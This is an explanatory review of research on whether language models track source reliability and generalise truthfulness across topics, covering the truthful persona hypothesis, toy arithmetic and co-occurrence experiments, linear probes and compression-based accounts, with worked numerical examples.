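# Whether language models represent source reliability and generalise truthfulness across topics

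## What the two questions ask and how they are tested

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Most of that text comes from the internet, where careful and careless authors write about the same topics, usually without a label to tell them apart. People ask these models questions and hope for true answers, so researchers want to know whether models distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones, and whether a model that is truthful on one topic will be truthful on others.

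*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) starts from claims on two websites. The CDC, the US public health agency, says that "most studies suggest COVID vaccines are safe", while InfoWars, a conspiracy site, says that "DNA contaminants in COVID shots can trigger cancer". A model trained on both sites learns to predict both claims. On what Joshi and colleagues describe as the classic view, a model asked whether the vaccines are safe would tend to give the more frequent statement, true or not. Alternatively, the model may have learned something that separates truth from falsehood, perhaps because truthful authors share recognisable features and the model learns to represent them as a group.

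The CDC is a less clear example of a reliable source now than it was in 2023. In November 2025 it changed its website to suggest that vaccines may cause autism, as Techdirt's angry *Clown Show* (2025) reports. By the following August, research by the US health secretary had not yet produced evidence of such a link, according to Seitz and Armour's *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (2026). A source's reliability therefore depends on the subject and the date, so a model trained on text from before and after the change has seen a CDC with two different records of reliability.

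### How a model learns from text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in". Given this prompt, a model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. In pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, an algorithm runs the model over a vast amount of text and, after each prediction, slightly adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for a prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token, and the formula has no term for whether the text is true.

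Tracking sources can still lower the penalty. If 70% of the documents on some question give a false answer and 30% give the true one, a model that can't tell the documents apart does best by assigning the answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, for an average penalty of about 0.61 (with natural logarithms). If the web address at the top of each document reveals which answer will follow, a model that uses the address can push the penalty close to zero. The penalty therefore encourages a model to keep track of sources, but not to prefer the accurate ones. The formula also doesn't determine which answer the model will favour when a question has no address above it. The model might favour the more common answer, or the question's wording might resemble that of careful authors and lead the model to favour the true one.

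Herrmann and Levinstein think it is a mistake to conclude from this, as some people do, that a text predictor cannot represent truth at all. In their view, this conclusion confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but humans track the truth in some domains as a by-product. Whether language models do something similar is an empirical question.

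Finetuning is further training, after pretraining, on a smaller, chosen dataset. Post-training is the finetuning that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. In a common version, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, people rate them, and training moves the model towards the answers with higher ratings. This process can reward truth directly, since raters may prefer true answers, but they may also prefer agreeable ones. A finding about a base model therefore may not hold for an assistant built from it.

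### Activations, probes and AUROC

A language model turns each token in its prompt into a vector, a list of numbers with thousands of entries in large models, and recomputes that vector at every layer. These vectors are the model's activations. If the model distinguishes true statements from false ones internally, the difference should appear somewhere in its activations.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for it. The probe multiplies each number in an activation vector **h** by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

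score = **w** · **h** + *b*

Researchers fit **w** and *b* on statements they know to be true or false. When the fit succeeds, they call the direction of **w** a truth direction.

In a toy model with two numbers per activation, **w** = (2, −1), *b* = −0.5, and any score above zero counts as "true".

| Statement | Activation | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1.2, 0.4) | 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5 | true |
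| Paris is in Japan | (0.3, 0.9) | 0.6 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −0.8 | false |

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) warn against reading a score like the 1.5 as a degree of confidence. For many common probes, the score is a distance from a dividing line, and rescaling it to between 0 and 1 does not make it a probability. A middling score might mean that the model does not clearly represent the statement as true or false, or only that the probe is poor.

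Many studies report AUROC instead, which depends only on how the scores rank. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. If the table also included a true statement with a score of −0.2 and a false one with a score of 0.4, there would be four pairs of one true and one false statement. The true statement would score higher in three of them, so the AUROC would be 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1, chance gives 0.5, and 0 means that every false statement outscores every true one. If every score rose by 5 on a new topic, the AUROC would stay at 0.75, but the probe would classify all four statements as true.

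### Rating, weighting, learning from and encoding a source

"The model knows which sources are reliable" can mean at least four things, and a model might do any of them without the rest.

A model might rate sources correctly when asked. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) includes prompts such as "Which source seems more dependable?", with two sources to choose from. But the training data includes what people say about InfoWars as well as what the site itself says, so a model can repeat the site's reputation even if it learned the site's claims just as readily as those of other sources.

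A language model might give a reliable source more weight in a prompt. Suppose a model answers 40 to a question about a percentage. If the prompt then says that a respected newspaper puts the figure at 60, the model changes its answer to 55, but if the prompt attributes the same figure to a fringe site, it moves only to 42. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tests for this pattern on a large scale. The researchers record a first answer, attribute a claim to one of 132 news sites, ask again, and correlate the size of the change with the site's reliability. They vary popularity separately, since a model could be favouring well-known sites rather than reliable ones. They also have the model rate each site before it revises its answer, to distinguish a model that misjudges the source from one that judges it correctly but fails to apply the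 judgement. *The SMeL Test* (2025) does not use numerical answers. In one of its tasks, the model gets a single untrustworthy page that answers the question, and the right response is to abstain.

Learning more from a reliable source happens in training, so the test prompt need not mention a source. An experimenter can invent two outlets, give one a good record and the other a bad one, plant new claims from both in the finetuning documents, and later ask about those claims without naming either outlet. If the good outlet's claims appear more often in the model's answers, the model has learned more from it. This sense is closest to the vaccine case, where the person asking names no website.

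Last, the model might have an internal signal of reliability that a probe could detect in the activations while the model processes a document. A model could have such a signal without using it. It could also give less weight to a bad page because of its sensational headline, without having any general representation of reliability.

All four need a measure of reliability, and the measures for real outlets are questionable. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) uses ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which it acknowledges are contested and centred on the English-speaking world. Ashkinaze and colleagues combine several rating systems, and note that reliability can depend on the topic, since Drugs.com deserves more trust on drugs than on films. Invented sources avoid the problem because the experimenter sets how often each one is right.

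### Truthfulness that carries over

Truthfulness needs a similar distinction. If a probe fitted on statements about cities also ranks true statements about medicine above false ones, a signal has transferred between topics. Herrmann and Levinstein call this uniformity and make it one of four conditions for calling something inside a model belief-like, along with accuracy, coherence and use. Uniformity fails if the same direction marks truth in both topics but with the sign reversed, so that the AUROC falls towards 0. The information is still there, but nobody could apply the probe to a new topic without first checking the sign.

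Truthful behaviour can also generalise across topics, for example if finetuning a model on truthful answers about health makes it more truthful about law. This counts as generalisation regardless of what the model represents internally.

Neither result establishes that an internal truth signal helps to produce the answers. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) attributes this difficulty to researchers training the probe after the model, so nothing ensures that the model relies on the information the probe picks up. Information is decodable if a probe can extract it, and causally used if it affects the output. The activations may contain much decodable information that later layers never use.

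Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out the usual checks. A control task gives the probe random labels to learn. If it does nearly as well on those as on the real ones, its success reflects its own flexibility more than the model's contents. Amnesic probing goes further and deletes the information, by subtracting from each activation its component along the probe's direction:

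**h̃** = **h** − (**h** · **w** / ‖**w**‖²) **w**

In the toy example, this turns (1.2, 0.4) into (0.4, 0.8), and (0.3, 0.9) into (0.42, 0.84). Both statements now score −0.5, so the probe can't be used to distinguish the France statement from the Japan one. If the model's answers also get worse, that is evidence that the model was using the removed information, although imperfect deletion can damage other information too. If the answers stay the same, the test is inconclusive, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. In activation patching, the experimenter instead copies the component from one input into another and checks whether the output changes accordingly.

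*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of vision models, argues that an analysis has to examine both what information is present in a model and what information the model uses. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) examine both for truth in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They measure how well probes transfer between domains. Separately, they steer the model along the directions they found and record the change in log *P*(correct answer) − log *P*(incorrect answer).

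### What can pass for truth

Joshi and colleagues count text as truthful when it is consistent with facts that most experts in the field accept. They define untruthful text as text that is plausible, wrong and supported by something in the training data, which excludes falsehoods a model makes up itself. These definitions are workable, but other properties coincide with truth on most test sets.

Researchers need statements with settled labels, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that settled truths also tend to be what most Westerners believe and what anyone can verify online. A probe fitted on such statements could be tracking truth, majority opinion or online verifiability. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges that truth probes likely capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts. Researchers can distinguish the two only by using statements on which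 they differ, such as popular misconceptions.

Agreement with the training data also differs from agreement with most people, because a few prolific websites can outweigh what most people think. In some experiments on artificial data, it is the only kind of "truth" available, because a source counts as reliable when its statements match those of the other sources. A model has access to the world only through its data. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which can be shown to be false with a map. If a model's training data never mentioned Bissau, the model has no support for the sentence or its denial, but a probe with two possible outputs must still pick one.

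A probe may also track what the prompt leads one to expect rather than truth. Ying and colleagues put an instruction to pretend to be dishonest before their statements, so that falsehood becomes the expected continuation and a probe that follows expectation gets the labels backwards. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) separate truth from obedience. They ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compare "(13)", which is correct but disobeys the instruction, with "[11]", which obeys it but is wrong. Because role-play makes it unclear whose view should count as the model's own, they use the default belief, meaning what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie.

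### What each kind of experiment can show

Training a small model from scratch on artificial data gives the experimenter the most control. The experimenter sets how often each source is right, so a difference between two trained models has a known cause. Artificial data is less realistic, though. In the data Joshi and colleagues used, a single token identifies the author of each statement, whereas a model that learns from web pages has to infer the author from the writing.

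Finetuning with planted sources applies the same logic to a full-sized model. It can show that a model is able to learn more from one source than from another, but not that the model did so in pretraining, where the cues are weaker and no experimenter set up the contrast between sources.

Behavioural tests measure the answers users receive, and they work on commercial models whose internals outsiders can't inspect. They are less good at showing why a model gives an answer. A model that agrees with the more reliable source may be responding to that source's fame, tone or position in the prompt, and a test can rule these out only by varying each one separately.

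A high probe score shows only that a property is decodable. A low score does not show that the property is absent, since the model may encode it in a form that a linear probe misses. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes mainly to generate hypotheses for causal tests, and they list evaluating alignment or safety from probe results among the inappropriate uses.

Finetuning on true or false answers directly tests whether behaviour carries over to other topics, but a model can give more truthful answers without a general grasp of truth. It may just have become better at answering questions, which is why Joshi and colleagues also finetune on ordinary trivia as a control. Or it may have learned only to say "no". They note that this is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions they train and test on, because many of the questions rest on a false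 premise. Such a model would look more truthful on every new topic whose questions were built the same way.

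## The truthful persona hypothesis and its test in an arithmetic world

Joshi and colleagues use the term "persona hypothesis" for the idea that a model could learn to represent truthful authors as a group. They published the final version of their paper at the EMNLP conference in November 2024.

The truthful persona hypothesis builds on *Language Models as Agent Models*, by Andreas (2022). A large collection of text contradicts itself, but each document usually has one author with one set of beliefs. A model can therefore predict the rest of a document better if it infers what kind of author wrote the beginning. Andreas demonstrated this with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another set, and the rest believed everything in both, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions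 each, without indicating who wrote which. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token of an article could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one type of author, the network generated that type's propositions 89% of the time.

### Personas, agents and text

Joshi and colleagues add a level above the author. They call each source an agent, so the CDC and InfoWars are both agents, and they describe an agent by a parameter θ that can cover both its beliefs and its writing style. A persona, with parameter λ, produces agents, and each agent produces statements *x*:

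θ<sub>agent</sub> ~ *p*(θ | λ<sub>persona</sub>)

*x* ~ *p*(*x* | θ<sub>agent</sub>)

The symbol ~ stands for a random draw. In Joshi and colleagues' example, the BBC and the *New York Times* come from the same persona, so their parameters lie close together, while InfoWars comes from a different one. Joshi and colleagues use "persona" to mean what a whole group of speakers has in common, whereas *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses it to mean the traits, values and stylistic habits that persist across a single speaker's documents.

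The hypothesis needs the extra level because it assumes that no author is right about everything. If the training data contained an author who was, a model could get a general notion of truth by imitating that author. Without one, the model might learn that a health agency is right about vaccines, an astronomy magazine about planets and a law journal about contracts. If it stores them as three unrelated authors, it has three local patterns and no way to apply any of them to a new subject. To get a signal that works on all three subjects, it has to connect the authors through shared features of their writing, which might include formal prose, citations and agreement on the few facts they all mention. A model that has made the connection can predict how the law journal would answer a question about planets, although the journal has never published anything on them.

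The same structure explains how one model can give contradictory answers. Summing over the personas *k* that might be behind a question, the model's prediction is

*P*(answer | question) = Σ<sub>k</sub> *P*(*k* | question) × *P*(answer | *k*, question)

Suppose a model can answer as one of two personas. The truthful persona says that COVID vaccines are safe with probability 0.95, and the untruthful one says so with probability 0.1. The question "Are COVID vaccines safe for humans?" resembles what careful authors write, so the model might give the truthful persona a weight of 0.8. The probability of the true answer is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78. "Why is the COVID vaccine so deadly?" resembles something from InfoWars, so the model might reverse the weights. The probability would then fall to 0.27, although the model has the same information about vaccines.

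The truthful persona hypothesis holds that language models infer a truthful or untruthful persona from the context, represent it in their activations and generate text to match. As evidence, Joshi and colleagues report that a probe on the question alone can partly predict whether the answer will be truthful, and that finetuning a model on truthful answers makes it more truthful on unrelated questions. The hypothesis also holds that this works only if truthful authors in the training data share features. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) builds on the hypothesis, proposing that probes aimed at a model's persona states may transfer better than probes fitted directly on its activations.

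### Operators with two meanings

To test the second part, Joshi and colleagues built a small arithmetic world in which they could remove the resemblance between truthful authors and retrain a model to see what changed, which nobody can do with the web.

Every statement in the arithmetic world is an equation such as A | 3 op 2 = 5, where A is the agent and op is an operator with two possible meanings. The experimenters choose at random which meaning counts as true. If the true meaning is addition and the false one is subtraction, 3 op 2 is 5 for an agent that uses the true meaning and 1 for an agent that uses the false one.

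The main experiment uses stranger operators. For one of them, the true meaning is "the first two digits of *x* + *x*", and the false meaning is "the last digit of *x* + *y*, plus the first two digits of *y*". For 23 op 48, the true answer is 46, and the false answer is 1 + 48 = 49. Joshi and colleagues made the two meanings about equally complex so that a model would learn both at around the same time.

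Each agent has a set probability of using the true meaning of each operator. This probability is between 0.8 and 1 for a truthful pairing of agent and operator and between 0 and 0.2 for an untruthful one, so no agent is perfectly consistent. To produce an equation, a program picks an agent, an operator and two numbers at random, then picks a meaning according to the agent's probability for that operator. The experimenters trained a tiny four-layer transformer, with 128 numbers in each activation vector, from scratch on 70% of the equations and kept the rest for testing.

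The main experiment has seven agents and four operators. Agents A, B and C use all four operators, while D, E, F and G never use op4. Joshi and colleagues compare two versions of the data. In the clustered version, A and B are truthful throughout and C is untruthful throughout. In the scattered version, each of the three is truthful on only two operators, with little or no overlap. Agents D to G are the same in both.

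| Data | Agent | op1 | op2 | op3 | op4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered | A | true | true | true | true |
| Clustered | B | true | true | true | true |
| Clustered | C | false | false | false | false |
| Scattered | A | true | true | false | false |
| Scattered | B | false | false | true | true |
| Scattered | C | false | true | false | true |
| Both | D | false | false | false | ? |
| Both | E | false | false | true | ? |
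| Both | F | false | true | true | ? |
| Both | G | true | true | true | ? |

The question marks are the test. What should the model predict when it gets an equation that begins with G and uses op4?

In both versions of the data, two of the three agents that use op4 favour its true meaning, so about 63% of the op4 equations are true. If the model relied on this frequency alone, it would treat D, E, F and G alike. If it instead predicts an agent's behaviour from the most similar agents, it should compare each of these four with A, B and C on the first three operators, then predict that the agent will use op4 as its closest match does.

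| Agent | Closest match, clustered data | Prediction for op4 | Closest match, scattered data | Prediction for op4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | C (3 of 3) | false | B and C (2 of 3) | true |
| E | C (2 of 3) | false | B (3 of 3) | true |
| F | A and B (2 of 3) | true | B and C (2 of 3) | true |
| G | A and B (3 of 3) | true | A (2 of 3) | false |

With clustered data, the model behaved much as this rule predicts. The probability it gave to the true answer on op4 rose from D to G. It generalised truthfully for G and untruthfully for D. Over ten runs with different operator definitions, the results varied much less for D and G than for E and F.

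With scattered data, Joshi and colleagues found no clear pattern across the four agents, and the model generalised untruthfully for G, the most truthful of them. They attribute this to G's resemblance to A, which is truthful on op1 and op2 but not on op4. An earlier version of the paper, based on four runs, said that probabilities in this condition swung between values near 0 and near 1.

The result for G is the most informative. G has a good record on every operator it uses, and the training data contains the true meaning of op4, from B and C. The model still did not apply that meaning to G, because no agent in the scattered data connects truthfulness on the first three operators with truthfulness on the fourth. This is good evidence for the second part of the hypothesis, at least in this small world. It also counts against the classic view that a model simply repeats the most frequent statement,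 since frequency can't explain why the clustered model treated D and G differently.

### What the truth probe adds

In a separate experiment, Joshi and colleagues used a probe to predict from the model's activations whether its answer to an unfinished equation would be truthful. This time they used four agents and 8, 12, 16 or 20 operators. In the clustered data, A and B are truthful on every operator and C and D on none. In the scattered data, the four agents are truthful on separate sets of operators. They trained the probe on half of the operators and tested it on the other half, scoring it by F1, a measure that balances false alarms against misses and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The probe did better with clustered data for every number of operators, and its scores varied more with scattered data.

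They take this as further support, but there is a simpler explanation. The same four agents appear in both the training and test halves, so in the clustered data a probe could succeed by learning that A and B mean "true" and C and D mean "false", even if the model stored all four as unrelated names. With scattered data, this shortcut leads to wrong predictions. If most of the operators on which A is truthful fall in the training half, few are left for the test half, so the probe learns to predict truth from A and is then tested on operators where A mostly gives false answers. The experiment on op4 doesn't have this problem, because the model has no op4 equations from D, E, F or G to memorise.

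### Does the model compute both answers?

A model could use a persona by inferring it first and then computing only the answer that fits, or by computing both answers and selecting one. Joshi and colleagues looked for the second process in the model trained on clustered data. They fitted one linear probe to predict the true answer and another to predict the false one, both from the last layer. Since answers can have several digits, each probe predicts only the first digit on which the two answers differ. For 23 op 48, with answers 46 and 49, one probe predicts 6 and the other predicts 9, both from the activation at the 4. They also fitted control probes to predict the answer to an unrelated operation, in case the activations contain the answers to every operation or the probe has learned to do the arithmetic itself.

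| Agent | True answer | Control | False answer | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 93% | 48% | 96% | 25% |
| E | 92% | 45% | 95% | 25% |
| F | 98% | 45% | 91% | 25% |
| G | 100% | 46% | 79% | 24% |

These are accuracies on op4. Both answers are decodable for every agent, far above the controls. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model computes and stores both, then "picks" one according to the persona. They suggest that this could help explain why finetuning can make a model more truthful, because it would only have to change which answer the model picks.

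The first half of that conclusion, that the model represents both answers, is better supported than the second, that it selects between them. Even the most truthful agents sometimes use the false meaning, so a well-trained model should give some probability to both answers. The model computes its output probabilities from the last layer, so that layer has to contain both. Probes would find them there whether the model selects between two finished answers or produces a blend in some other way. The false answer is hardest to decode for G, the agent for which the model gives it the least probability, which fits this reading. Joshi and colleagues used only probes here, and to show selection an experimenter would have to change the persona signal, for example by copying it from an equation by G into one by D, and check that the answer flips while the model still represents both candidates.

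Larger models provide better evidence that a model can still represent the correct answer when it outputs a wrong one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, finetuned models of up to 12 billion parameters to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make a systematic error when it mentions Bob. In an addition task, the model should approve a sum for Bob only if its first digit is one too high. The finetuning gives the model no reason to keep any probability on the correct answer in Bob's prompts. Linear probes trained only on Alice's prompts still tracked the correct answer in Bob's, especially in the middle layers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts.

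It is less clear how complete such an answer is inside the model. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave three-digit additions to Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Probes on its late layers recovered the first digit of the correct sum with over 90% accuracy, even on problems the model got wrong. To check whether the probes were doing the addition themselves, the researchers also tried to decode the two numbers being added, and could do so almost perfectly as early as layer 5. The sum became decodable only much later, so the probes were not just adding the inputs. Still, Sun and colleagues think it more likely that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the sum than that they read off a finished answer. The same may be true of the tiny transformer.

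### From arithmetic to the web

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that every equation names its agent. Andreas's encyclopedia experiment suggests that a model can infer the type of author without such labels, since the network did so from the propositions alone. But the encyclopedia has only three types of author, who differ sharply in what they assert, and a one-line question contains much weaker clues.

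A more serious gap is that the experimenters built the clusters into the data. The hypothesis assumes that no author is truthful on every subject, yet in the clustered data A and B are truthful on every operator. The scattered data, in which agents are right about different things, looks more like the health agency and the law journal, and the model failed to generalise in that setting. But the scattered agents also differ from real specialists because they are mostly wrong outside their own operators, while a law journal rarely writes about planets. Neither version tests the case that motivates the hypothesis, in which specialists keep to their own subjects but share some recognisable feature.

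In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) tested whether real falsehoods cluster, using 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked the factuality of each event. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label were "certain-false". Two events from the same article were both certain-false about twice as often as they would be by chance (0.09% against 0.044%). This is weak evidence that falsehoods cluster, because the label in this kind of annotation marks an event that the article presents as not having happened. An accurate report that a minister did not resign would count, so the study found that denials cluster, which does not establish that errors do.

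The label "true" is also arbitrary in the arithmetic world. The experimenters assigned it at random, so they could swap the labels on every operator without changing any equations. A and B would then be the untruthful cluster, and the model would make the same predictions. The model learned that agents who agree on some operators tend to agree on others. This kind of learning would produce a truthful persona if truthful authors cluster, but it would produce a conspiracist persona in the same way, and nothing in the mechanism favours either one when the question gives no hint about which to use.

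True and false statements in real text may also differ in difficulty, which the design rules out by making the two meanings equally complex. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions followed a single consistent rule, models of four sizes gave the correct one between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability, where 50% means no preference. The figures fell slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. When the errors were random, the largest model gave the correct solution 59% of the probability. This data contained no agents, so some preference for truth can arise just because scattered errors are harder to predict than correct answers. Web text could easily mix this effect with the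 persona effect.

Style is the hardest confound to remove. The agents in the arithmetic world have no style and differ only in which meanings they use, so the experiment tests whether a model can group authors by shared beliefs. But when Joshi and colleagues describe real sources, they mention formality as well as consistency with certain facts. They also think the persona signal in their question-only probe probably reflects the question's style or false assumptions. A model that grouped authors by tone alone would look truthful on most tests, because careful authors tend to write formally. It would fail on a formal, well-footnoted pseudoscientific paper or a correct answer in forum slang.

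Ravfogel and colleagues argue that a model can learn to separate true from false statements without cues from the author's style. They trained small transformers on pairs of statements that were either both correct or both random, with no difference in wording. The models first memorised the facts and later developed a direction that separated true from false, which helped them predict the second statement in a pair. Like the persona hypothesis, this explanation relies on true statements occurring together, which Ravfogel and colleagues describe as a simple way to quantify that hypothesis. But in their explanation, the model compares a statement with what it has memorised instead of using the author's style.

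Joshi and colleagues mention that the signal could also come from fact-checking websites such as FactCheck.org, which label some statements as true or false. A model could use these few labels to sort the rest. They regard this as compatible with their hypothesis, because a model could group statements by a fact-checker's verdict as well as by other features. But if verdicts, tone and shared beliefs can all define a persona, almost any way of telling true text from false would fit the first part of the hypothesis. The second part is easier to disprove, because it predicts that a model should be unable to generalise truthfully to contexts for which its training data contains no truthful statements.

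## Training from scratch on mixed true and false text

In the arithmetic world of Joshi and colleagues, a model could learn which statements to expect by learning which agents agree with one another. Researchers in two other lines of work train small models on text that mixes true and false statements without naming agents. They ask whether learning to predict this text is enough to make a model treat the true statements differently. One explanation for such a difference depends on where true statements appear, and the other on how false statements vary.

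### True statements near other true statements

Ravfogel and colleagues assume that true statements tend to occur together, as do false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. If a text claims that the moon landing was a hoax, a model that detects the falsehood can assign a higher probability to a later claim that the Earth is flat.

Each artificial document in the experiment has four tokens, *x y x′ y′*. The first and third are subjects, such as "the capital of France", and the second and fourth are attributes, such as "Paris". A program makes each document true with probability ρ. In a true document, both attributes are correct. In a false one, the program draws both at random from the full list of attributes.

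Suppose the list contains 100 cities and 80% of documents are true. A model that has memorised the capitals but ignores the first statement always gives "Tokyo" a probability of 0.8 + 0.2/100 = 0.802 as the capital of Japan. A model that checks the first statement can predict the capital more accurately.

| Document so far | Probability that the document is true | Best probability for Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
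| France, Paris, Japan | 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.01) ≈ 0.998 | 0.998 |
| France, Rome, Japan | 0 | 0.01 |

"Rome" can only come from a false document, in which Tokyo is no likelier than any other city. Using this information lowers the average penalty on the last token from about 1.41 to 0.93. With a very long list of attributes, the most a model can save by knowing whether the document is true is

*H*(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

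This is 0.69 when half the documents are true, but only 0.056 when 99% are, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' main experiments. The benefit of tracking truth is small in that setting, but the models still learn to do it.

A model that learns this pattern becomes less likely to give the correct answer after a falsehood. For example, even if it has memorised that Tokyo is the capital of Japan, its internal representation of truth leads it to lower the probability of "Tokyo" after a false statement. Such a representation can therefore develop because it helps a model predict false text.

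### How a single layer separates true from false

The main model is a transformer with one attention layer, trained on 512 subjects and 512 attributes. The attention layer roughly averages the subject and attribute vectors. After training, a subject's vector and its correct attribute's vector point in nearly opposite directions, so they mostly cancel in a true statement. The model then applies normalisation, which rescales each activation to a fixed length.

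A simplified version with three numbers per activation shows why the rescaling matters. The first number is for France, the second is for Italy, and the third is always 1. A country adds 3 to its number, and its capital subtracts 3 from the same number.

| Statement | Before normalisation | Length | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| France, Rome | (3, −3, 1) | 4.36 | (0.69, −0.69, 0.23) |
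| Italy, Paris | (−3, 3, 1) | 4.36 | (−0.69, 0.69, 0.23) |

Before normalisation, the true statement lies exactly halfway between the two false ones, so no linear probe can separate it from both. After normalisation, a probe can separate them using the third number, which is 1 for the true statement and 0.23 for the false ones. Normalisation also shrinks the part of the activation that favours "Tokyo", which makes the model less confident about the next answer. Ravfogel and colleagues prove both effects for an idealised version of their model. In the trained model, the linear separation also appeared only after normalisation.

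Training had two phases. The model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches. It predicted the correct attribute in over 99% of true documents and was just as confident of that attribute in false ones. After around 7,500 batches, or about a million examples, a linear separation between true and false appeared abruptly. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident of the memorised attribute in false documents. The separation took longer to appear when falsehoods were rarer, but it appeared even when only one document in 1,000 was false. When no documents were false, the model had not developed the separation by the end of training.

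### Evidence from larger models

To move closer to ordinary language, the researchers trained transformers of two, five and nine layers on sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual claims. They paired each sentence with another of the same truth value. The models again memorised facts first and separated true from false later. Each model saw only one kind of fact, such as where people work, and the researchers left generalisation between kinds of fact to future work. The experiment therefore explains how a truth direction could arise within a topic, but not why it would carry over to another.

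They also tested Meta's Llama 3 8B on sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. A linear probe separated true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. Adding the difference between the average "true" and average "false" activations to layer 11 usually made the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences, which is evidence that this direction causally affects the output. The drop in probability after false sentences is weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because a model that simply continues any pattern in its prompt would also produce it.

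The two phases are harder to find in a model trained on web text. Ravfogel and colleagues examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, which are copies saved at different points in its training. They measured how often each one completed facts correctly and how well a probe could distinguish true contexts from false ones.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
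| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

Memorisation rose faster at first, but the truth signal grew alongside it rather than after it had finished. The researchers suggest this happens because the model is continually exposed to new facts. They found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. The toy model shows one way a truth direction can form, but the process may differ in larger models.

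Progress may not be steady either. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model, by showing them obvious truths and falsehoods as examples and then asking about surprising ones, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", which is true but sounds false. From one checkpoint to the next, the model switched back and forth between following what is true and what sounds true, although its accuracy on ordinary benchmarks was stable. Larger models were generally steadier on the tests, but they switched in the same way on harder tasks. A single checkpoint is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has learned to track truth.

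### One correct answer and many possible errors

In Ravfogel and colleagues' data, false attributes are random, so only the correct attribute regularly appears with its subject. The second explanation is based on this regularity. Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, argued that language models favour correct statements when the false alternatives are harder to compress. A model that predicts text well can also store it compactly, and one correct rule takes less space than thousands of unrelated mistakes.

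The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported strong support for this idea. A model with 3.5 million parameters, trained on equal numbers of correct and randomly wrong solutions to mathematical problems, gave the correct solution a higher probability in 83% of test pairs. When the training data contained nine wrong solutions for every correct one, the figure was still 67%. A revised version from November 2026, *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, found that this measure greatly exaggerates the effect.

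The main data in the revised version contains 5,000 problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution. In one problem, the task is to simplify 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x*, and the correct answer is 2*x* + 15. A random error might give 2*x* + 11. In another dataset, every wrong solution follows the same false rule, that *a*(*b* + *c*) equals *ab* + *c*, which gives 2*x* + 5.

On average, a problem has 12 possible random errors. Consider a model that has no preference for truth and only copies frequencies. It gives 0.50 to the correct answer and divides the other 0.50 among the 12 errors, so each gets about 0.04. If an experimenter compares the correct answer with any one error, the correct answer wins by 12 to 1. The model would score 100% on such pairs without favouring truth at all. Krestnikov calls this problem mass splitting, and avoids it by adding up all the possible errors:

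share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + *P*(error 1) + … + *P*(error 12))

For the model that copies frequencies, the share is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.50) = 50%. Only a share above 50% indicates a preference for the correct answer.

| Parameters | Random errors, pairs won | Random errors, share | Random errors, share when each problem appears once | One false rule, share when each problem appears once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
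| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
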